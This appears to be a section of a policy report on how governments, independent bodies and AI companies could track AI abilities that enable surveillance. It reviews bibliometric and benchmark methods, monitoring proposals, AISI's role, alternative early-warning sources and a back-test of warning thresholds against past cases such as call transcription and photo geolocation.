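*Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, CSET, 2021) is the closest precedent for tracking the abilities in this report. It tests a method on re-identification across cameras, speaker recognition, and image synthesis, which produces realistic pictures, including deepfakes.

For each topic, the researchers chose 10 to 20 "seed papers," influential studies from different years. They looked these up in CSET's Map of Science, a database that groups research papers into clusters by their citations to one another. If most of the seed papers fell in one cluster, they used that cluster to represent the topic and counted its papers by year, country and institution. They then read papers in the cluster to find a common benchmark and charted the best scores on it over time.

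| | Re-identification | Speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Seed papers in the main cluster | 12 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| Papers in the cluster, 2010–2020 | 3,282 | 1,938 |
| Average annual growth in papers | 40% | 33% |
| Benchmark result | Score rose from 34 to 69.4 out of 100, 2018–2021 | Error rate fell from 7.8% to 0.52%, 2017–2020 |

The growth in papers thus came with large gains in performance, which a count of papers alone could not have shown.

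Clark and colleagues compare the two growth rates with 27 percent a year for AI research as a whole, but their own chart shows AI papers rising from about 141,000 in 2010 to 271,000 in 2020, or roughly 7 percent a year. If the chart is right, both topics stood out much more than the researchers reported. New fields often grow quickly in percentage terms, though, and the re-identification cluster had only 27 papers in 2010.

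The method failed on image synthesis. The best cluster contained only seven of the 12 seed papers and mixed them with work on other uses of the same technique. The rest of the research was scattered among clusters on topics such as face recognition and deepfake detection. The researchers suggest combining several clusters in such cases. CSET avoided the problem in its 2022 count of surveillance research by searching for task names instead of following citations. Work relevant to geolocation might be scattered too, since it ranges from matching photographs to building general-purpose chatbots.

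A more basic limitation is that the researchers chose re-identification and speaker recognition because they already thought these topics mattered to policymakers. The study shows that published data can track a suspected component, but not that the data would have picked it out from thousands of other topics. The method also misses secret and commercial research and provides no information about prices.

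### The proposal for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) asked governments to build permanent teams to measure AI. They named pedestrian re-identification and speaker recognition as abilities to watch, and mentioned that AI could radically reduce the cost of surveillance. They also proposed early warning systems and a national record of harms. They therefore raised two of this report's concerns, cheap surveillance and overlooked components, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

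Their proposal also leaves a problem unresolved. They expected data on security-related abilities to help a government gain "a strategic edge," for example by showing which institutions were leading the field. That may be reasonable for defense, but governments are also among those most likely to abuse transcription and re-identification. A monitor inside the state might therefore end up identifying capabilities for its own security service to acquire. For surveillance harms, there is a good case for an independent monitor that publishes its warnings.

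Publication can also cause harm. Clark and colleagues observe that a field tends to attract more investment once it settles on a performance metric. Whittlestone and Clark recommend using competitions and better tests to speed up commercially useful research. A public leaderboard for finding a person's home in a photograph could have the same effect, and stalkers would be able to see from the winning entries which program to use.

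Monitors can reduce this risk by publishing the trend and keeping the test questions secret. Similarly, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives overall results but withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. But secrecy makes the results harder to check and prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests on later models. It also achieves little once an ability is widely publicized. By April 2025, when people were sharing chatbots' location guesses for fun, stalkers would have learned little more from a published error rate than they could find out for themselves.

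### What became of the two proposals

Using Whittlestone and Clark's definitions of measurement and monitoring, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that the British government still lacked the infrastructure to track AI effectively as of July 2023. It urged ministers to start small pilot projects immediately, including a public record of AI harms and better data on the use of computing power. It also warned that relying on outsiders for data would give the government a picture skewed by commercial interests.

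AISI began testing models that November and has since evaluated more than 30. It is the closest thing to the government team Whittlestone and Clark wanted, but it concentrates on different abilities. Its report covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of human control, safeguards and effects on society. Surveillance is not one of these six areas, though the work on society could include it. AISI also tracks some components, such as retrieving DNA sequences from online databases, a step toward designing circular pieces of DNA for genetic engineering. At first, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

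Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not act, private companies would fund monitoring to suit their own commercial interests. This has partly happened at Anthropic, where Clark already worked when he wrote the proposal. He returned to the subject in *Information Markets and AI Development* (Clark, 2023), under the heading "technical observatories." In March 2026, Anthropic opened an institute led by Clark, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The institute combines the company's teams for testing dangerous abilities, studying how people use AI and tracking AI's effects on the economy.

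Anthropic argues that the institute can use information that only builders of advanced AI have, and promises to report candidly. The company's geolocation test was a real contribution because no government had published one, and it even showed Anthropic's own models leading on a worrying ability. But a company still decides what to test and when to stop. The prediction was therefore right about who would step in, but there is weaker evidence that commercial interests have distorted the results.

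Even an accurate warning can change nothing. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government," and advised starting with pilots that a particular department had asked for. AISI has strong connections but little power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it cannot legally compel companies to share them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI confirmed that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

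Lack of access matters less for components, because a monitor can often buy or download the relevant product. Whittlestone and Clark proposed this kind of testing, without access to companies' secrets. Acting on a warning is harder, so the procedure assigns a response before the result is known. For example, if cheap software crosses the threshold for transcribing a minority language, a digital rights group could tell activists to stop discussing names by phone, and an export agency could review sales of interception equipment. Neither needs permission from an AI developer. In a comment on *gpt2 five years on*, Clark conceded that a good base of facts does not guarantee a sensible discussion, but he thought it was probably a prerequisite.

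### Other sources of early warning

Crime-script analysis applies the step-by-step approach to ordinary crime. The criminologist Derek Cornish proposed it in 1994 to write out everything an offender does before, during and after a crime. A script for stalking might include finding the victim's accounts, collecting her photographs, identifying her street and waiting there. Researchers can build scripts from police files and interviews with victims, so the scripts can include steps that an AI specialist might not think of.

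Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical estimates in a structured way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine types of cyberattack. For one type, they asked nine experts how higher benchmark scores would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

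They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is a serious weakness for tracking components, because components often mainly affect quantities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. In their models, AI appears to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing damage, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues drew attention to reconnaissance and avoiding detection. The two teams asked different questions, but a monitor would get a different list of components from each.

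The remaining methods use records left by buyers, inventors and users. Procurement notices and contracts can show what an agency wants and sometimes why. The jail in Suffolk County was using software to search prisoners' calls by April 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released Whisper, so anyone who collected jail contracts could have found an existing market for this capability. Patents may show a commercial purpose that a research paper omits, as Kalluri and colleagues found for surveillance. But patent offices usually publish applications only 18 months after filing, and many inventions never reach a customer.

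AI companies can also study their usage logs without letting staff read individual conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This protects ordinary users' privacy and can reveal an ordinary but growing use, such as bulk translation. But the minimum size may hide a dangerous customer who works alone, like the consultant who built Mali's interception platform.

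| Method | What it can reveal early | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack chains and crime scripts | The step that limits a known harm | Harms that nobody has described |
| Expert elicitation | Likely effects before any incident | Changes in volume, on which experts disagree most |
| Research papers and benchmarks | Abilities still in the laboratory | Secret work, prices and actual use |
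| Patents | Uses that companies hope to sell | Recent inventions and free software |
| Procurement records | Who wants an ability, and for what | Secret purchases and individual offenders |
| Privacy-preserving usage logs | Routine misuse by many customers | Lone users and models on private computers |

A step-by-step analysis is the natural starting point because monitors can use it to decide what to look for in the other records. Procurement records are probably the best addition for harms by public agencies, but they are little help against stalkers, who don't get their tools through public contracts.

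### A test on past cases

The table shows whether a simplified version of the procedure would have worked for the three abilities, using only evidence that was public at the time. An ability goes on the watch list when a published result suggests that it works for some real targets. It triggers a warning when a small actor could obtain it cheaply. The author chose the milestones.

| Ability | Could have joined the watch list | Could have triggered a warning |
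|---|---|---|
| Transcribing phone calls | October 2016, when Microsoft matched professional transcribers | September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper for free |
| Linking anonymous writing to its author | 2012, when a program identified authors among 100,000 candidates | February 2026, when researchers did it with general-purpose models |
| Locating an ordinary photograph | 2023, when OpenAI warned that GPT-4V could expose people's locations | April 2025, when ChatGPT subscribers got o3 |

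The gap between watch list and warning was about six years for transcription, 14 for writing and two for photographs. That was enough time to build a good test and run it repeatedly. But an ability that stays on a watch list for 14 years may come to seem harmless, which is a reason to publish new scores every year as well as an alert.

The warning dates depend on the actor. For transcription, 2022 is reasonable for a small organization with little money, but it is too late for American jails and 18 years too late for the NSA. For anonymous writing, researchers published their measurements in 2026, but suitable models may have been on sale earlier. A monitor who had repeated the 2012 test on each new generation of models might have found out whether they were.

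These results make the procedure look better than it is, because anyone choosing thresholds today knows which abilities became important. We also don't know how many harmless abilities the same rules would have flagged, because nobody has made the list needed to count them.

Suppose a monitor had flagged any ability whose best benchmark score closed at least half of the remaining gap to a perfect score within about three years. In CSET's data, this rule would have flagged re-identification and speaker recognition, but also GLUE and SuperGLUE, two general tests of language understanding that Clark and colleagues include for comparison. These are the only four series for which the study gives figures, and only the first two measure a specific surveillance ability. The sample is tiny, and researchers tend to chart benchmarks that are improving. Still, fast progress alone cannot distinguish an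 enabling component from AI progress in general.

The rule would not have flagged everything. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a competition for robots that pick items and place them on shelves. Whittlestone and Clark believed Amazon ended it because progress was slower than the company had hoped. A fair back-test would need to include many cases of slow progress like this one, as well as abilities that improved quickly without contributing to serious harm.

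*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that anyone claiming early warning should define the event in absolute terms, fix the method before seeing the results, include cases in which nothing happens, and set a maximum rate of false alarms. The paper predicts when abilities will appear during a model's training, which is a different problem, but the same rules apply to finding enabling components. To show with 95 percent confidence that a rule flags fewer than 5 percent of harmless abilities, a monitor would have to test it on at least 59 of them without any false alarms (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05).

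Starting from harms should reduce false alarms because it shortens the list of candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five abilities become enabling components in a year, and that a rule catches four of them but also flags 10 percent of harmless abilities. If a monitor applies the rule to 300 research topics that include all five, it will produce about 34 flags, of which 12 percent will be correct. If the monitor applies it instead to a list of 30 bottleneck abilities that includes all five, it will produce six or seven flags, of which about 62 percent will be correct. However, an ability that nobody has connected to a harm won't be on the shorter list and will never be tested. To find such abilities, a monitor could reserve some time each year for a wider search of research topics and contracts.

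The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If one person spends two days checking each flag, even the 34 from the wide search would take only about 68 working days a year. But developers would rightly reject a rule that made them pause training after every flag if 88 percent of the flags were false alarms.
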